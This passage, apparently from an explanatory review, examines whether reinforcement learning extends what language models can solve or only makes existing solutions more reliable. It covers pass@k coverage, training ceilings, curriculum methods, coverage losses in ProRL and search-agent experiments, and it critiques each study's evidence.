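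This limits what an evaluator can infer from a rare success, but the warning is still useful. Duan compared problems within a narrow range of success rates, where any forecast based on those rates will look weak. He also found that forecasts explained over half of the predictable variation in final accuracy, about twice the share they explained for improvement. Someone worried about a dangerous ability usually needs to know the final accuracy. When a model has a few rare successes, an evaluator has reason to expect that training will make it reliable at some of these tasks, but can't predict well which ones. If the developer already has a trained version of the model, testing that version will reveal more.

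### Whether the ceiling is too low to matter

The compounding argument faces a serious objection. Suppose the most training can do for any single step is turn success within 400 attempts into success on the first. The model could then handle far longer tasks than before, but only if the base model already gets each step right fairly often. The table shows the best possible result for a task whose steps are all equally hard.

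| Base model's success rate per step | Highest rate after training | 50% horizon after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.97% | 2,200 steps |
| 1% | 98.2% | 38 steps |
| 0.1% | 33% | less than 1 step |
| 0.001% | 0.4% | less than 1 step |

A base model with a 2% success rate per step has almost no chance of finishing even a five-step task, so extending its horizon to 2,200 steps is an enormous gain. But if the base model's success rate is 0.1%, the trained model still usually fails at the first step. On this view, training lets a model do much more of what it can already do, but the gains eventually stop. An exponentially longer task isn't necessarily more impressive, and a model limited in this way couldn't keep improving itself as AlphaGo Zero did.

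The usual reply is that developers can repeat the process. Each round starts from the model trained in the previous one, so behaviour that was too rare to learn from may become common enough. If each round multiplies the odds by 148, the probability of a one-in-a-million solution rises to 0.015% after one round, 2.2% after two and 77% after three.

This calculation makes the reply look stronger than it is. Three rounds with the same reward have the same effect as one round with the KL penalty strength β cut to a third. The model also has to find a success in the first round, and it almost never will when its success rate is one in a million. If training affected each problem separately, further rounds would add nothing.

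Repetition helps only if learning to solve some problems also makes success on harder ones more likely. In the twenty-step example, a model that gets each step right half the time finishes a five-step task in 3% of attempts, which is often enough to learn from. Suppose practice on five-step tasks raises its reliability to 90% per step, and this carries over to longer tasks. It will then finish a twenty-step task 12% of the time and can learn from those successes, without needing the one-in-a-million success. In Go, self-play provides suitable practice automatically, because the opponent improves along with the player and there are always some wins to learn from.

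Yue and colleagues repeated the reweighting hundreds of times and coverage still fell, so repetition alone isn't enough. But they used a fixed set of problems rather than adding harder ones as the model improved.

Ordinary training has a ceiling, but it can rise if the model gets suitable new problems or outside help. How much the ceiling matters depends on the work. Routine software maintenance may contain few steps that a good base model almost never gets right, in which case being able to complete longer tasks is very useful. But a proof of an open conjecture may depend on one idea that the model never produces.

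### Steps the model cannot do

More reliable steps elsewhere can't rescue a task with a step that the model never gets right. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests checking for such steps before training by measuring two things. One is whether the model ever completes the whole task within a feasible number of attempts. The other is whether it can do each part separately, for example when it receives correct work up to that point. The combination suggests what kind of training to try:

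| Completes the whole task at least occasionally | Can do each part | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| No | Yes | Practice at combining the parts |
| No | No | Teaching the missing parts first, for example by distillation |
| Yes | No | Checking whether the tests of the parts are valid |

In the last case, the model may have memorised the answer or found a different route to it.

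These measurements are harder to make than they look in the table. Many tasks can be divided into parts in more than one way, and a badly worded test can make a model appear to lack a skill it has. Testing the parts separately can also make a task look easier than it is, because a model may apply a theorem perfectly when instructed to but fail to use it unprompted in a long proof. Qu cites experiments in which reinforcement learning mainly helped models carry out solutions already familiar to them, while weak planning still prevented them from solving less familiar problems.

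### When no attempt succeeds

A model may be able to do every step of a task and still learn nothing from attempting the whole task. In the twenty-step example, only about one in 131,000 groups of eight rollouts would contain a success to learn from.

Qu tested this with three small language models on artificial tasks that combine simple operations. Some models could perform every operation reliably but didn't improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised practice at combining the operations, they occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

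Rewarding each step is one way around the problem. If the model gets a step right half the time, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts at that step will contain both successes and failures, so the model can learn from nearly every group. But this requires a way to check the steps, which may be much harder than checking the final answer. Starting with shorter or easier tasks avoids the need to check steps, as long as what the model learns carries over to longer tasks.

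*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* combines easier problems with a teacher's help. The researchers counted how many attempts a model needed to solve each training problem, up to 256. They chose ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it didn't solve at all, taking those closest to the two cut-offs. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems, then trained it with ordinary GRPO on a range of difficulties that it could partly solve. They ran this process three times, remeasuring the model's abilities each time.

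The experiment tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Training with the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a base model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem. The models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of these. By subtraction, they also failed 38 problems that the base models had solved.

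This is good evidence that coverage can grow, but it doesn't show that outcome rewards alone are enough, because the teacher's solutions gave the models outside information, as in distillation. The main comparison also includes no model that received only the teacher's solutions, so it can't separate their effect from that of the reinforcement learning.

Some of the base scores are suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of AIME 2024 and 12.2% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts, whereas a model half its size solved about 62% of AIME problems in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Perhaps the base models often reached the output length limit or failed to give an answer in the required form, and part of the gain came from fixing that. With Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR also beat the curriculum on AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

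The counts of individual problems don't match the percentages either. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the benchmark scores imply about 53 unsolved problems, but the paper reports 86. The average improvement is therefore more trustworthy than the figure of 226.

### Solutions that training loses

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared, question by question, what models could solve before and after reinforcement learning. It allowed up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. Many of the tests covered areas outside mathematics, such as logic, science, factual knowledge and programming.

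| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained by training | Lost by training | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. The ProRL results are particularly relevant because its developers trained it for an unusually long time and took several measures to keep it exploring, including a KL penalty and periodic resets of the penalty's reference model. Prolonged training brought some new successes, but the second version still lost more than three questions for each one it gained.

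That ratio makes the losses look worse than they are, because the base model had solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, so there were about three times as many to lose as to gain. After training, the model no longer solved 6.8% of the questions the base model had solved, but it did solve 5.7% of the rest. The base model had failed every attempt at these newly solved questions, often thousands of times, so 5.7% isn't negligible.

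With 8,192 attempts, the base model beat the first ProRL version on AIME 2024, 93.3% to 83.3%. That lead may reflect more varied guesses, because even random guessing would hit almost every AIME answer in that many attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can accept a right answer without examining the reasoning. Outside mathematics, the second ProRL version gained 39 questions and lost 113. Guessing is less likely to explain all of those losses, though some of the questions also have short answers that a model could guess.

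The losses can grow as training continues. In a separate run, Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and measured its coverage at 256 attempts every 30 steps. By step 30, the model had gained 13 Olympiad problems and lost 22. By step 300, it had gained only 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. On two other benchmarks, coverage rose above the base model's partway through training and then fell below it. Someone who needs coverage may therefore do better with an earlier version of the model.

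Supervised training on the dataset used for reinforcement learning did not reduce coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Wu and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, and another with supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, the DAPO version did better on a single attempt, with 40.8% against 36.0%. With 256 attempts, it solved 55.1% of the problems, compared with 63.2% for the base model and 66.9% for the supervised version. DAPO did increase coverage on the two AIME exams, but those have only 30 problems each.

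Developers can't reliably detect lost coverage by measuring how random a model's wording is. In the first ProRL version, the average randomness of individual tokens rose, yet the final answers became much less varied. Less varied answers help on questions with one correct answer, as long as the model has settled on the right one.

Such losses matter for formal proof, but much less to someone who takes the model's first answer. On a graph-colouring task, ProRL training raised success on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, though the base and trained models both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the base model had the higher success rate with 1,024 attempts, at 40% against 30%, but training raised single-attempt success from 4% to 28%.

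### Evidence that the limit can move

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning expands an agent's abilities comes from the search experiment by Zhai and colleagues. They introduced PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when the agent can use its tools at most T times per attempt. It extends pass@k to tasks where an agent gathers information as it goes. If a question requires two searches, an agent limited to one can't answer it by the intended route, however many times it tries.

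The trained agent's lead on two-stage questions, 81 solved out of 100 against 77, came with five searches allowed. The full results show how many of these questions each agent solved within 64 attempts under other limits:

| Searches allowed per attempt | Base agent | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| 1 | 67 | 71 | 54 |
| 2 | 76 | 80 | 72 |
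| 3 | 76 | 78 | 75 |
| 5 | 77 | 81 | 73 |

The trained agent did better than the base agent in every row, which is some evidence that the difference is real. The rows aren't independent, though, because they share the same questions and trained agent. Both agents stopped improving much after two searches, so training didn't teach the agent to make use of longer chains of searches. According to Zhai and colleagues, the reweighting mostly changed how the agent used what it found.

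Within 64 attempts, the base agent also answered 67 of the questions with only one search, so most of the questions didn't strictly require the two-stage reasoning the experiment was meant to test. The trained agent did better even without searching, when it had no new information to combine. Since an answer had to match the expected one almost exactly, training may have helped partly by teaching the agent to answer in the right form.

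Other results in the paper show that the count can easily change by a few questions. The agent solved 78 questions after 850 training steps and 81 after 1,000, although its training reward showed no upward trend in between. Supervised fine-tuning on search questions raised the number of maths problems solved from 84 to 89, even though the training included no mathematics. A net gain of four questions, with one 7-billion-parameter model and one simple search tool, is too little evidence for a general conclusion about agents.

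*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the model it starts from. Applying it directly to versions of a model saved during pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. But 32 attempts may be too few for the base model to match the trained one. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the first version of ProRL outperformed its base model on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts tested. This is stronger evidence of expansion, though only on selected tasks.

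Experiments with artificial skills allow a cleaner test, because researchers can control what the model has learned. Qu describes a 2025 experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld combinations such as f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and this ability transferred to new settings, so the training did more than make a few known solutions more likely. A defender of the sharpening view could still call this reweighting at the level of single steps, because the models already had the individual skills.

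This is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do than the search experiment was, because the researchers knew which combinations the earlier training had left out. Together with Qu's results, it also suggests that this works only if the model produces some complete solutions during training, or receives help until it does. The artificial tasks have exact rules and answers that a program can check. The skills that go into designing a good experiment are much harder to identify, and practice at combining them is much harder to arrange.
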